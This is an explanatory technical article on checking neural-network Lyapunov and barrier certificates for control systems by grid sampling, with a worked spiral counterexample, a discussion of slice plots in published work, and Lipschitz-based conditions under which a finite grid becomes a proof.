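# Checking a learned Lyapunov function on a finite grid: what samples can prove, and when sparse violations matter

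## What does a learned Lyapunov or barrier function claim?

A Lyapunov function is used in control theory to prove that a moving system settles at a chosen resting state, without solving the equations of motion. It assigns one number to each state, much as energy does, and if that number falls along every possible motion, the system has to come to rest. A barrier function is used to prove that a system never enters a forbidden set of states. The theory of Lyapunov functions is more than a century old, but for most of that time engineers had to find them by hand, one system at a time, as Dawson, Gao and Fan recount in their survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022). More recently, researchers have begun to train neural networks to serve as these functions. A trained network counts as a proof only once someone has shown that it meets certain conditions at every state. Often the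 only test is to evaluate the network at the points of a grid, and how much that test is worth depends on the exact conditions.

The state x of a system is a list of numbers, such as the angle and angular velocity of a pendulum. It changes according to ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the rate of change of x over time and the vector field f gives that rate at each state. In a controlled system, the rate also depends on an input u, such as the torque of a motor. Once a controller chooses u from the current state, the rate depends only on x, so the equation again has the form ẋ = f(x). An equilibrium is a state where f is zero, so a system that starts there stays there. By convention, the equilibrium is at the origin.

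Now take a smooth function V that gives a number for each state. By the chain rule, V changes along the motion at the rate

V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x),

the gradient of V times the vector field. Control theorists call this the Lie derivative. It depends on the state x alone and not on where the trajectory came from or where it will go, which is why anyone can compute it at a single point, and why testing it point by point is so tempting.

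For systems that move in discrete steps from a state x to a next state g(x), the difference V(g(x)) − V(x) replaces V̇. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a widely used verification program, uses this difference. The same difference is useful when f is unknown. *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* (Chang and Gao, 2021) estimates V̇ by dividing the change in V between two recorded states by the time between them.

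### Lyapunov's conditions

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, state the conditions in their usual form. On a region D that contains the origin:

- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 for every other state x in D;
- V̇(x) < 0 for every other state x in D.

A function that meets all three conditions is a Lyapunov function. Until someone has proved that it meets them, it is a candidate. The third line is the decrease condition. A stricter version, V̇ < −aV for some positive number a, also guarantees that V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−at).

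These conditions are enough to prove convergence to the origin from any sublevel set (the states where V is at most some value c) that is closed, bounded and contained in D. A trajectory could leave the set only by raising V above c, but V is decreasing wherever it equals c, so the set is invariant. Inside it, V keeps decreasing and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit v. If v were positive, the trajectory would stay among the states where V lies between v and c, a closed and bounded set that excludes the origin. The continuous function V̇ has a maximum on this set, which is some negative number −m. V would therefore fall by at least m per unit of time and be below v after time (c − v)/m, which contradicts v being its limit. So v is zero, and since V is zero only at the origin, the trajectory converges to the origin.

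The second half of this argument requires V̇ to be negative at every state in the set, since that is what makes m positive. If V̇ is zero at even one state, m may be zero, and then the argument does not prove convergence. Chang and colleagues therefore conclude that estimating how far a candidate violates the conditions is not enough, because the guarantee has to cover all states in D.

The region of attraction is the set of states from which the system converges. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) treats a closed and bounded sublevel set on which the decrease condition holds as an inner estimate of that region, meaning that it lies inside the true region and may be much smaller. Some authors, including Chang and colleagues, call the estimate itself the "region of attraction". The sublevel set must also lie inside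 D. If D is a box and the decrease condition holds throughout it, a trajectory can still leave the box while V is falling and enter states where the decrease condition has not been established. The verification conditions in *Actor-Critic Physics-informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (2024) therefore also require V to exceed c everywhere on the boundary of the box. This is not enough in discrete time, because a state can jump over the boundary in one step and land where V is low but the decrease condition fails, as *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) illustrates.

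V̇ tends to zero at the origin, so a numerical test cannot reliably confirm its sign nearby. Chang and colleagues exclude a small ball around the origin from their verification, while Bechihi and Kapnopoulos analyse that neighbourhood separately.

### Barrier functions

For safety the object of interest is a function h that is at most zero on the states the system may occupy. Dawson and colleagues use this sign convention and warn that other authors reverse it. The unsafe states must all have h > 0, the starting states must all have h ≤ 0, and at every state

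ḣ(x) ≤ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the Lie derivative of h, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = γh with γ positive. The inequality then gives h(x(t)) ≤ h(x(0))·e^(−γt), and a trajectory that starts with h at or below zero never gets above it. Well inside the safe set h may rise. It may do so only at a rate that shrinks to nothing as h approaches zero, so the state can drift towards the edge but cannot cross it.

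The barrier condition does not guarantee that the system settles, but a Lyapunov function also supplies barriers. If V̇ < −aV on D and c is positive, then h = V − c satisfies ḣ < −aV < −a(V − c) = −ah, which is the barrier condition with γ = a. Each sublevel set of V inside D is therefore also a safe set.

### Training a network to meet the conditions

A network has thousands of adjustable weights, and training means changing them step by step so as to reduce a penalty. Ideally the penalty would be the worst violation of the conditions anywhere in D. Finding that maximum is a hard search problem, so Chang and colleagues train on an average over N sampled states x₁, …, x_N, the empirical Lyapunov risk:

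(1/N) Σ [ max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V̇(xᵢ)) ] + V(0)²

The first term is positive where V is negative, the second where V rises, and the last when V is not zero at the origin. Gradient descent adjusts V and can adjust the controller at the same time. Chang and colleagues used 500 or 1,000 samples on four robot-control problems. Dawson and colleagues minimised a related loss for a pendulum over 10,000 states drawn uniformly. Both groups recommend smooth networks for continuous time, with activation functions such as tanh, because V̇ contains the gradient of V. *Hyperlyve* (2026), which presents an exact verifier for piecewise-linear networks, adapts the same risk for its training loss. Barrier functions are trained the same way, with the barrier inequality in place of Lyapunov's.

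Some designs guarantee the first two conditions before training starts. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos subtract the network's output at the origin from its output, square the difference, and add a positive quadratic term. The result is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere for any weights. Only the decrease condition remains, and it involves the dynamics as well as the network.

A true Lyapunov function has zero risk on any sample of any size, as Chang and Gao point out, but zero risk on a sample does not prove that a function is a Lyapunov function. Dawson and colleagues write that zero loss provides "only statistical evidence of validity", since the loss does not cover the states between the samples. Adding samples also would not catch violations where V̇ is zero, because the penalty max(0, V̇) is zero there even though the decrease condition fails.

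*PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-variable case of this kind. The candidate V = x² + sin²(πx) is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, but it has a hump at P ≈ 0.56 and a dip at Q ≈ 0.90. The system is ẋ = u − x(x − P)(x − Q). When the input u is zero, a positive state below P moves down towards the origin, one between P and Q moves up towards Q, and one above Q moves down towards Q. V decreases in all three cases, so V̇ is negative at every positive state except P and Q, where it is zero. The risk is therefore zero on every sample of positive states, even one that contains P and Q. Yet a system that starts above P ends up at Q and never reaches the origin. One remedy Zhong and colleagues mention is a margin, where the loss penalises any state at which V̇ is not below −ε, for a small positive ε. They do not consider this a complete fix, and their own proposal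 is a network built so that V cannot have such humps and dips.

### The spiral example

One small system is enough to make most of these distinctions numerical. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, constructed it with a flaw of known size and place. The state is a point (x₁, x₂) in the plane, and

ẋ₁ = −λx₁ + 2x₂

ẋ₂ = −2x₁ − λx₂

The candidate is the squared distance from the origin, V = x₁² + x₂², and the region is the ring 0.7 ≤ |x| ≤ 1, on which V runs from 0.49 to 1. The number λ depends on the state. It equals 1 everywhere except in a disc of radius 0.01 around the point (0.8, 0). Inside the disc, at distance r from its centre,

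λ = 1.01·(r/0.01) − 0.01,

so that λ falls in a straight line from 1 at the edge to −0.01 at the centre.

Where λ is 1, the state spirals clockwise toward the origin, and its distance from the origin shrinks as e^(−t). It crosses the ring in about 0.36 units of time and turns about 41 degrees as it does. Fewer than one in a hundred of the trajectories that start evenly spread around the outer edge pass through the disc.

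The rate of change of V follows by substitution:

V̇ = 2x₁ẋ₁ + 2x₂ẋ₂ = −2λx₁² + 4x₁x₂ − 4x₁x₂ − 2λx₂² = −2λV.

The rotation cancels, so the sign of V̇ depends only on λ. V rises exactly where λ is negative, which means r < 0.01 × 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0001. This small region is the growth set. At its centre, V is 0.64 and V̇ is 0.0128, its largest value on the ring.

Under the stricter condition V̇ < −aV the flaw is much larger. Since V̇ = −2λV, the condition fails wherever λ ≤ a/2, and for a below 2 that is the disc of radius

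0.01 × (a/2 + 0.01)/1.01.

The radius is 0.00505 for a = 1 and 0.00995 for a = 1.99. When a is just below 2, the violation set (the states where V does not fall fast enough) is therefore almost the whole disc, and its area is about 10,000 times that of the growth set. Liu and colleagues take a = 2, but V̇ is exactly −2V outside the disc, so the strict inequality would fail on the entire ring. Any value slightly below 2 avoids this problem.

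V̇ also changes abruptly in this example, dropping from 0.0128 at the centre of the disc to −1.31 at the point (0.81, 0) on its edge, a distance of 0.01. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between them, so any Lipschitz constant for V̇ on this ring must be at least 132.

Because of the speck, V is not a Lyapunov function on the ring. The system still converges to the origin, as Liu and colleagues show with a theorem about candidates whose violation sets are small. A violation therefore refutes the candidate without proving the system unstable. The empirical Lyapunov risk would almost certainly miss this violation. The growth set takes up about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the ring's area, so 10,000 states drawn uniformly from the ring all fall outside it with a probability of about 99.98%, and the risk is then exactly zero.

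## How is the decrease condition tested on a grid, and what can a clean grid miss?

Once the loss reaches zero on the training samples, researchers often test the network again on a regular grid. The test requires only the network and either a model of the system or recordings of its motion.

### From the region to the plot

The tester first chooses a region, usually a box that gives a range for each state variable. Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues suggest basing this choice on prior knowledge of the system or on simulations (*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems*, 2020). The grid spacing then determines how many points the tester must check. Halving the spacing doubles the number of points along every axis, which multiplies the total by four for two state variables and by 512 for nine.

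The tester also has to choose whether to check V̇ < 0 or the stricter V̇ < −aV. They leave out a small ball around the equilibrium, where V̇ is too close to zero to test reliably.

At each remaining point, a program computes V̇. If the tester knows f, the program computes ∇V by automatic differentiation (the routine that training software uses for gradients), which is exact apart from rounding, and multiplies it by f. Otherwise, the program estimates V̇ by a finite difference between successive recorded states. Deka, Valle and Tomlin (2022), in *Koopman-based Neural Lyapunov functions for general attractors*, use finite differences both to test a candidate and to correct it. Their example is the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-variable system that settles into a repeating loop, and their candidate is a weighted sum of 18 learned functions. With their first choice of weights, V did not fall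 steadily along randomly sampled trajectories. V is linear in the weights, so each sampled state gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy. They discarded all weights that failed at any sample, then repeated this with new trajectories. Their evidence for the resulting function is also a sample of trajectories, which started inside its sublevel set and stayed there. For polynomial candidates, they add a formal proof.

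Finally, the program colours the points that fail, and the tester reports their share of the grid or the largest V̇ among them. The largest V̇ means little without the scale of V, because multiplying V by 100 makes it 100 times as large without changing whether V is a Lyapunov function.

A grid can also be used to estimate the region of attraction. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos include a grid point in the estimate if V̇ is negative at every grid point where V is no larger than at that point, and they train the network to maximize the number of included points. They describe the result as an inner approximation of the true region, but on a finite grid it may not be one, because a point can pass the test that would fail if the states between grid points were checked. They therefore follow the grid test with a solver that covers those states too.

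One plot can show the whole grid when there are two state variables, but with more than three, the grid soon becomes too large to compute. One drone model discussed below has nine. At the spacing its designers used, 0.008, a grid over the full range of their training data would have about 5 × 10²⁶ points, and a computer that tested a billion points per second would need about 15 billion years. Testers therefore usually check a slice, in which they fix seven of the nine variables, typically at zero, and vary the other two over a grid. With a thousand points per axis, the slice has a million points, which is easy to compute and plot.

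### A check on seven simulated systems

Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021) relied on such slices in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*. They trained one function V for both stability and safety. V should be zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and it should be at most c on safe states and above c on unsafe ones. At every state, some input should achieve V̇ ≤ −aV, and the same input should work for all values of uncertain quantities, such as a drone's mass.

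At a fixed state and input, a finite test can prove the inequality for all values of these uncertain quantities, because V̇ is a linear function of them plus a constant. If the inequality holds at every combination of their extreme values, it holds at every combination in between. This argument does not cover the states between grid points.

After training, they plotted the violations on one slice for each of seven simulated systems, with all other state variables at zero.

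| System | State variables | Variables on the slice | Largest gap between neighbouring points | Worst violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, simple model | 5 | two position errors | 0.008 | 0.0225 |
| Car with sideslip | 7 | two position errors | 0.004 | none |
| 3D quadrotor | 9 | horizontal and vertical position | 0.008 | 0.00019 |
| Drone near the ground, with a learned model of the airflow | 6 | horizontal and vertical position | 0.008 | "very small", no figure |
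| 2D quadrotor among obstacles | 6 | horizontal and vertical position | 0.003 | below 0.073 |
| Satellite rendezvous | 4 | relative position | not stated | below 0.055 |
| Segway | 4 | position and tilt | not stated | "minor", no figure |

The authors define the violation as the positive part of V̇, summed over the extreme parameter values. This is a weaker test than the condition they trained for. For the 3D quadrotor they set a = 1 and c = 10, so where V equals 10 it should fall at a rate of at least 10. The plot marks a state only if V is rising, so a state where V equals 10 and falls at a rate of 1 would count as clean, although it misses the condition by 9.

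The simpler car's violations lie near the origin. The authors suspect they occur because no single input can hold the car at zero error for every possible curvature of the road. In simulation, the car does drift away from zero and settle at a roughly constant error. The satellite's violations are harmless because they lie outside the set V is meant to cover. They are all in a corner where every state is at least 11.7 units from the target, and the authors class everything beyond 9 units as unsafe.

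The results for the 3D quadrotor are less reassuring. A coarser plot of the same slice showed violations in different regions from the finer one. The authors attribute this to the grid size and take it as a sign that the violations are sparse. It also means that the plotted regions depended on where the grid points fell, so a third grid might show different ones.

The only slice with no violations belongs to the car with sideslip, but the authors doubt that the condition holds everywhere for this car. In simulation it did not settle exactly on its target path, so they think other slices are likely to contain violations. Its largest tracking error was also higher than that of the simpler car, whose slice did contain violations (1.03 compared with 0.75), though the two models differ in more than their certificates.

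In the main text, they argue that because the violations are sparse, the theory of almost Lyapunov functions "applies" and the assurances of safety and stability survive. In the supplement, they "do not claim to have exhaustively verified" the functions, and write only that the theory may extend to functions of this kind. The supplement's more careful wording fits the evidence better, because the theorem of Liu and colleagues limits the volume of each connected piece of the violation set in the full state space, and a two-dimensional slice of a nine-dimensional space does not measure that volume.

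The simulations provide separate evidence. The controllers respected the safety constraints in every trial on four of the systems, and the 2D quadrotor reached its goal without a collision in 83% of trials. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that such results do not replace rigorous verification.

### Plots as evidence in newer papers

More recent papers still draw conclusions from plots and samples. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) presents contour plots of learned Lyapunov and barrier functions for a connected automated vehicle. The Lyapunov function is lowest at the equilibrium, and the paper takes the steep slope around that point as a sign of strong corrective behaviour. It concludes from the two plots that the functions "capture both stability and safety-relevant structures".

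A contour plot of V can support the first two of Lyapunov's conditions but not the decrease condition, which also depends on f. In the spiral example, the contours are circles whether or not the vector field contains the flaw.

*Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* (2025) builds a quadratic candidate V from the recorded velocity errors of two robot joints, using a network trained on 99 samples. The paper reports that V decays exponentially despite measurement noise, and derives a safety guarantee that holds with a stated probability. It also notes that the noise can undermine the learned stability proof. The recorded decay is direct evidence about the states the joints passed through, but other states need a further argument.

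### Violations between the points

In the spiral example, a grid can miss the flaw completely. Suppose the square from −1 to 1 is divided into 100 × 100 cells and V̇ is evaluated at the centre of each. The flaw is confined to a disc of radius 0.01 around (0.8, 0), and the nearest cell centres, (0.79, ±0.01) and (0.81, ±0.01), are all 0.014 from that point. V̇ is therefore exactly −2V at all 10,000 grid points, just as it would be without the flaw. About 4,000 of these points lie in the ring, where the largest sampled V̇ is no higher than −0.98, while the true maximum is +0.0128.

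Testing at the corners of the cells gives 101 × 101 nodes at the same spacing of 0.02. One of them is (0.8, 0), where V̇ = 0.0128, so the candidate fails. Finding this violation was luck, because V̇ would have been negative at every node on the ring if the grid had been shifted by slightly more than 0.0001.

How much luck it takes depends on the inequality. If the tester places a grid with spacing 0.02 at random, the probability that a node lands on a state that fails is

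- about 1 in 13,000 for the condition V̇ < 0;
- about 20% for V̇ < −V;
- about 78% for V̇ < −1.99V.

Testing the stricter condition V̇ < −aV makes the same flaw easier to find, so it is useful even when the decay rate doesn't matter. V̇ has to rise from −2V through all the intermediate values before it becomes positive, so the states around the peak fail the stricter test too.

The share of failing nodes is an equally unreliable estimate of the flaw's size. On the grid that hits the flaw, one of roughly 4,000 nodes on the ring fails, which suggests that V rises on about 0.025% of the ring's area. The true share is about 13,000 times smaller. The other grid misses the flaw and gives an estimate of zero.

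To be sure of hitting the growth set with a square grid, the tester would need a spacing of about 0.00014, or some 200 million points over the square. Even this figure assumes that the tester already knows the size of the flaw. (A bound on how fast V̇ can change, its Lipschitz constant, can replace that knowledge.)

A missed violation also distorts estimates of the region of attraction. Under Bechihi and Kapnopoulos's counting rule, the grid of cell centres would accept the whole unit disc, up to V = 1. But the decrease condition already fails at V ≈ 0.64, so Lyapunov's theorem applies only below that level. The system does converge from the whole disc, but the grid check does not prove this.

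### States off the slice

A finer grid on the slice still tests no states outside it. A two-dimensional slice has zero volume in a nine-dimensional state space, just as a plane does in three dimensions. If V̇ is continuous and negative on the slice, it is also negative at nearby states outside it, but the plot does not show how far this extends.

If we add a third variable to the spiral example, with ẋ₃ = −λx₃, and add x₃² to V, then V̇ is still −2λV. We then replace the disc with a ball of radius 0.01 around (0.8, 0, 0.1) and define λ inside it by the same formula as before. On the slice x₃ = 0, λ is 1 everywhere, so a grid on that slice finds no violations at any spacing. V still rises near the centre of the ball, 0.1 from the slice.

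Fixing variables at zero creates a more specific problem, because zero is often an unusual value. On five of the seven slices in the table, every velocity is zero. Each position's term in V̇ is the slope of V in that position times a velocity, so all the position terms vanish on these slices. These slopes have no effect on the test there, although they affect V̇ once the drone moves. Dawson and colleagues started their 3D quadrotor simulations with positions, velocities and angles all at 1, well away from the slice they plotted.

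Plotting several slices, including some at nonzero speeds, gives a better chance of finding failures, but any finite number of slices still has zero volume in the state space.

### The excluded ball and the edge of the region

If V̇ is negative everywhere in the region outside the small ball that the tester excluded, trajectories from a sublevel set inside the region reach the smallest sublevel set that contains the ball. This set can be much larger than the ball if the sublevel sets are long, thin ellipses. The test doesn't establish what trajectories do inside it. For instance, if λ in the spiral example is changed to (|x| − 0.05)/0.05 for all states within 0.1 of the origin, a test that excludes these states gives the same result as before. But λ is now negative within 0.05 of the origin and positive just beyond, so trajectories approach a circle of radius 0.05 instead of converging to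 the origin.

Linearisation can rule this out. If every eigenvalue of the matrix of partial derivatives of f at the origin has a negative real part, all trajectories that start close enough to the origin converge to it. The original spiral example meets this condition because its eigenvalues are −1 ± 2i. However, the theorem does not give the size of the neighbourhood, so the excluded ball may extend beyond it. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos address this by bounding how far f departs from its linear part, then choosing the quadratic term in V so that V̇ is certain to be negative near the origin.

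At the outer edge, a tester can claim a larger region of attraction than the test supports. Suppose someone tests the original spiral example only on the square from −0.75 to 0.75, which does not contain the flaw, and then reports V ≤ 1 as the region of attraction. The state (0.74, 0.6) lies in both sets. V is falling there, but the state is moving to the right, and after about 0.025 units of time it leaves the square and enters untested states. Chen and colleagues avoid this error by using only the sublevel set below the smallest value of V outside the tested region, which is 0.5625 here.

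The edge of the tested region is easy to overlook on a slice, because a level curve that closes within the plot may belong to a sublevel set that extends beyond the tested range of a variable that isn't plotted. Dawson and colleagues recommend adding a safety constraint that stops the system from leaving the region covered by the training data. For the 3D quadrotor, as they describe it, the constraint doesn't fully do this. The safe set includes states at or above ground level with a norm of up to 3, so it allows a tilt of 2 radians, but the angles in the training data stop at about 1.57.

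### Errors in V̇ itself

A finite-difference estimate of V̇ can miss a violation even at a state where V̇ is positive, because it gives the average of V̇ over a time step, and a brief rise can disappear in the average. At the centre of the disc in the spiral example, the state moves at a speed of 1.6 and leaves the growth set after about 0.00006 units of time. Over a step of 0.001, V falls overall, and the finite difference is about −0.09, although the true V̇ at the centre is +0.0128. A test starting there would detect the violation only if the step were shorter than about 0.00012.

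A finite difference can also produce false violations. Outside the disc, V̇ is −2V, but a finite difference over a step of 0.01 gives −1.98V. If the condition were V̇ < −1.99V, all the states outside the disc would satisfy it but appear to fail.

Shorter steps reduce both errors but amplify noise. If each recorded value of V can be wrong by 0.0001, the difference between two of them can be wrong by 0.0002. Dividing by a step of 0.001 turns this into an error of 0.2 in V̇, about 16 times the largest true value of V̇ on the ring.

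### Searching for the worst point

A grid samples every part of the region at the same density. A gradient-based search, which machine-learning researchers call an adversarial search, instead starts from several states and moves each one in the direction in which V̇ rises fastest. It takes many small steps, returns to the boundary whenever a step leaves the region, and stops when it can no longer increase V̇. If V̇ is positive at a final state, that state is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by evaluating V̇ there. To test the stricter condition, the search increases V̇ + aV instead.

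The search can move through all the state variables at once, so it doesn't need to be restricted to a slice. Each step takes about as much computation as a few evaluations of V̇, even in nine dimensions. The search can also reach a violation from anywhere on a slope that leads up to it, whereas a grid detects the violation only if a grid point falls on it.

In the spiral example, V̇ = −2V outside the disc, so V̇ increases towards the origin. A search on the ring therefore moves straight inwards and normally stops at the inner edge, where V̇ is −0.98. If it starts in the narrow strip directly behind the disc, as seen from the origin, it enters the disc. There, V̇ rises steeply towards the disc's centre, so the search ends at the centre and finds the violation. The disc and the strip together cover about 0.29% of the ring, which is about 150,000 times the area of the growth set.

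A thousand searches from random starting states would have about a 95% chance of finding the violation, if they take steps of 0.001 and shorten them near the peak. Each search needs at most a few hundred steps. A randomly placed grid with a million points on the ring takes roughly as much computation as the thousand searches, and has about a 2% chance of finding the violation when it tests the condition V̇ < 0.

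These odds depend on which function the search maximizes. With a = 2, V̇ + aV and its gradient are zero everywhere outside the disc, so a search that starts there has no direction to follow. Only searches that start inside the disc succeed, and the probability of success with a thousand searches drops to about 18%.

If every search finds no violation, the tester has learned only that the maximum of V̇ is at least as high as the highest value found. A proof requires an upper bound on the maximum, which climbing cannot provide. The 95% figure also doesn't apply to an unknown system, because the calculation used the exact size and position of the flaw. If the disc were a tenth as wide, the probability would be about 25%, even with suitably shorter steps.

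Chen and colleagues find counterexamples with a mixed-integer solver, which covers the whole region. For the piecewise systems they study, the solver either returns a state where the condition fails or proves that none exists. A counterexample from either method helps training, because the learner can add it to the samples and try again. Dawson and colleagues suggest doing this to remove the violations that remained on their slices.

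## When does a finite grid amount to a proof?

A grid check becomes a proof when the tester also knows how fast V̇ can change between one state and another. Suppose V̇ has Lipschitz constant α on the region, and let r be the covering radius of the samples, which is the greatest distance from any state in the region to its nearest sample. For any state x with nearest sample s,

V̇(x) ≤ V̇(s) + α|x − s| ≤ V̇(s) + αr.

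Therefore, if V̇ is below −αr at every sample, it is below zero at every state in the region. This argument is deterministic, and it is sound as long as α is an upper bound and the samples cover the region.

A sample where V̇ is zero or positive refutes the candidate. If V̇ lies between −αr and zero, the sample is inconclusive because V is falling there but may be rising nearby. The tester then needs more samples around that point.

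If V̇ is below zero by a margin m at a sample, the decrease condition holds at every state closer than m/α to that sample. This limits what samples on a slice can prove about states outside it. In the three-variable version of the spiral example, the margin on the slice is at most 2 and α is more than 130, so the samples prove nothing about states more than about 0.015 from the slice, and the flaw is 0.1 from it.

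A true Lyapunov function always passes on a fine enough grid if the region is closed and bounded and excludes the equilibrium. V̇ then has a largest value −m on the region, with m positive, and any grid with r below m/α is fine enough. Rescaling V doesn't allow a coarser grid, because the margins and α change by the same factor.

For the stricter condition V̇ < −aV, the tester applies the same argument to V̇ + aV, whose Lipschitz constant is at most α + aM₁. Here M₁ is the largest length of the gradient of V on the region.

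### Where α comes from

V̇ is the product of ∇V and f, so bounds on these two give a bound on α. Let M₁ be as above and L₀ the largest length of f. Let L₁ and M₂ be Lipschitz constants for f and ∇V. For two states x and y, subtract and add ∇V(x)·f(y):

V̇(x) − V̇(y) = ∇V(x)·(f(x) − f(y)) + f(y)·(∇V(x) − ∇V(y)).

The first term is at most M₁L₁|x − y| in size, and the second at most L₀M₂|x − y|. So V̇ has Lipschitz constant

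α = M₁L₁ + M₂L₀.

This is a lemma in the paper by Liu and colleagues, who also give the constants for the spiral example. On the ring, ∇V is 2x, so M₁ = M₂ = 2. The speed, |x|√(λ² + 4), is at most √5. They computed L₁ numerically as 90.78, which gives α ≈ 186.

A numerical estimate of a Lipschitz constant can be too low, which would invalidate the proof, but a hand calculation shows that this one is not. Inside the disc, the derivative of f is the sum of two matrices. The norm of the first is √(λ² + 4), so it is at most √5. The norm of the second is |x| times the slope of λ, so it is at most 0.81 × 101. L₁ is therefore at most 84.1.

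The formula for α is also somewhat loose. Differentiating V̇ = −2λ|x|² directly gives a Lipschitz constant of about 136. The formula gives a larger value because it bounds each factor separately, and so counts the rotation of the vector field, which cancels in V̇.

### The number of points

If the spiral example had no flaw, V̇ would be −2V on the whole ring, and the smallest margin would be 0.98, at the inner edge. A grid would then need r below 0.98/186, or about 0.0053. A square cell's corners are the points farthest from its centre, so the spacing can be √2 times r, or about 0.0075. The square from −1 to 1 would then need about 72,000 points, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second.

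In n dimensions, the corner of a cell with side h is h√n/2 from its centre, so a grid over the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ needs (√n/r)ⁿ points. With the same α and the same margin, the number of points grows with n as follows.

| State variables | Points per axis | Total points | Time at a billion points per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 269 | 72,000 | under a millisecond |
| 3 | 329 | 36 million | 0.04 seconds |
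| 6 | 465 | 10¹⁶ | about four months |
| 9 | 570 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 200 million years |
| 12 | 658 | 6.5 × 10³³ | 2 × 10¹⁷ years |

Even if the points could be arranged so that balls of radius r around them filled the twelve-dimensional cube without overlapping, the tester would still need about 7 × 10³⁰ points. The looseness of α also increases the number of points needed. Using 136 instead of 186 cuts the two-dimensional grid from 72,000 points to about 38,000, and the twelve-dimensional one by a factor of 44.

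### The grid and the flaw

The spiral example has a flaw, so no grid should certify the whole ring. The 100 × 100 grid of cell centres described earlier missed the flaw, and V̇ is negative at every one of its points. But this grid has r = 0.014, which makes αr about 2.6. The largest margin anywhere on the ring is 2, so the grid does not certify a single cell.

A grid of 300 × 300 cells is fine enough to be useful, with r = 0.0047 and αr = 0.88. Away from the disc, the margin is at least 0.96, even at the few cell centres just inside the ring's inner edge, so all of those cells pass. The four cells that meet at (0.8, 0) fail. Their centres are inside the disc, 0.0047 from that point, and V̇ at the centres is about −0.6. An ordinary grid check would pass these cells because V̇ is negative at their centres, even though they contain a violation. With α known, the check doesn't pass them, because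 a margin of 0.6 is less than αr and so can't rule out a violation within the cell.

The four cells cover about 0.01% of the ring, several thousand times the area of the growth set. A finer grid shrinks the uncertified area towards the growth set but never eliminates it, because the state at the centre of the disc, where V̇ is 0.0128, always lies within r of some sample, and V̇ at that sample cannot be as low as −αr.

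This argument holds only if α is a true upper bound on the slope of V̇. Suppose the tester estimates α from the 100 × 100 grid, as the steepest change in V̇ between neighbouring points on the ring. None of these points is in the disc, and outside the disc the slope of V̇ is never more than 4. With α = 4, αr is 0.057, well below the smallest sampled margin of 0.98, so the test accepts a candidate that is not a Lyapunov function. Multiplying the estimate by ten would not prevent this. A steep, narrow violation that lies between the samples has no effect on any estimate of α based on those samples.

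### The vanishing margin at the equilibrium

If the region contains the equilibrium, a uniform grid fails at any spacing. V̇ is zero at the origin, so V̇(s) is at least −α|s| at a sample s. Some sample must lie within r of the origin, and there V̇ is at least −αr. The test therefore always leaves an area around the origin unverified.

With a single α for the whole region, the hole can be large. For the 300 × 300 grid and α = 186, it extends to a radius of 0.66. But that value of α comes entirely from the disc. Elsewhere the slope of V̇ is 4|x|, which shrinks towards the origin, so the tester can use a layered grid that becomes finer near the origin.

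Take the spiral example without its disc, and consider the states between ρ and 2ρ from the origin. If a 12 × 12 grid exactly covers the surrounding square, r is just under ρ/4. Among the cells that need checking, those nearest the origin have the lowest margin, about 1.4ρ², and V̇ can rise by at most about ρ² within them. V̇ can rise by more within cells farther out, but the margin grows faster, so every cell passes. The calculation is the same for every ρ. Ten layers, each half the size of the one before, use 1,440 points and shrink the hole around the origin to a radius of about 0.001. A uniform grid as fine as the innermost layer would have about 38 million points.

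No finite number of layers reaches the origin, so the last hole needs a separate argument, usually from the linearised system. Let A be the matrix of partial derivatives of f at the origin. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, the equation AᵀP + PA = −I has a positive definite solution P, and V_L = xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function for the linear system ẋ = Ax. Suppose also that f differs from Ax by at most K|x|² near the origin. Then

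V̇_L ≤ −|x|² + 2‖P‖K|x|³,

where ‖P‖ is the largest eigenvalue of P. The right-hand side is negative for every state other than the origin with |x| below 1/(2‖P‖K). Unlike the eigenvalue condition alone, this gives the size of the neighbourhood. In the spiral example, f is exactly linear up to the edge of the disc, so K is zero and the argument covers every state with |x| < 0.79.

The two results must then be joined, and *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems* by Bobiti and Lazar (2016) contains a theorem for this. The theorem assumes that samples show a function W decreases on a sublevel set, except possibly in a hole around the origin, and that a sublevel set of V_L covers the hole and lies within the larger set. Outside the hole, W falls at some minimum rate, so every trajectory enters the inner set after a finite time, where V_L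 guarantees that it converges.

### Boxes of different sizes

The layered grid works because it puts samples where the margin is small compared with the local slope. Bobiti and Lazar automate this placement. They start with one box that covers the region and test its centre. If the centre passes, they accept the whole box. Otherwise, they split the box into smaller ones and test those, down to a minimum size chosen in advance. Branch-and-bound verifiers for neural networks also split regions this way, but they bound the function over each region by other means.

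Each box has its own bound in place of a global α. For a function F that should be negative, they expand F around the centre s of the box:

|F(x) − F(s)| ≤ a|x − s| + b.

Here a is the length of the gradient of F at s, and b bounds the second-order remainder over the whole box. Interval arithmetic gives b by replacing each variable with the range it covers in the box and computing a range that must contain the result. The box passes if F(s) is below −(aδ + b), where δ is the box's largest half-width. The tester needs a formula for the system but doesn't have to guess a Lipschitz constant.

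In the spiral example, local bounds greatly reduce the number of points needed. A 12 × 12 grid is enough for every part of the ring outside the boxes that touch the disc. Splitting those boxes four times adds fewer than a hundred points and leaves only a few small boxes near the disc's centre undecided. The 300 × 300 grid used 90,000 points to get much the same result.

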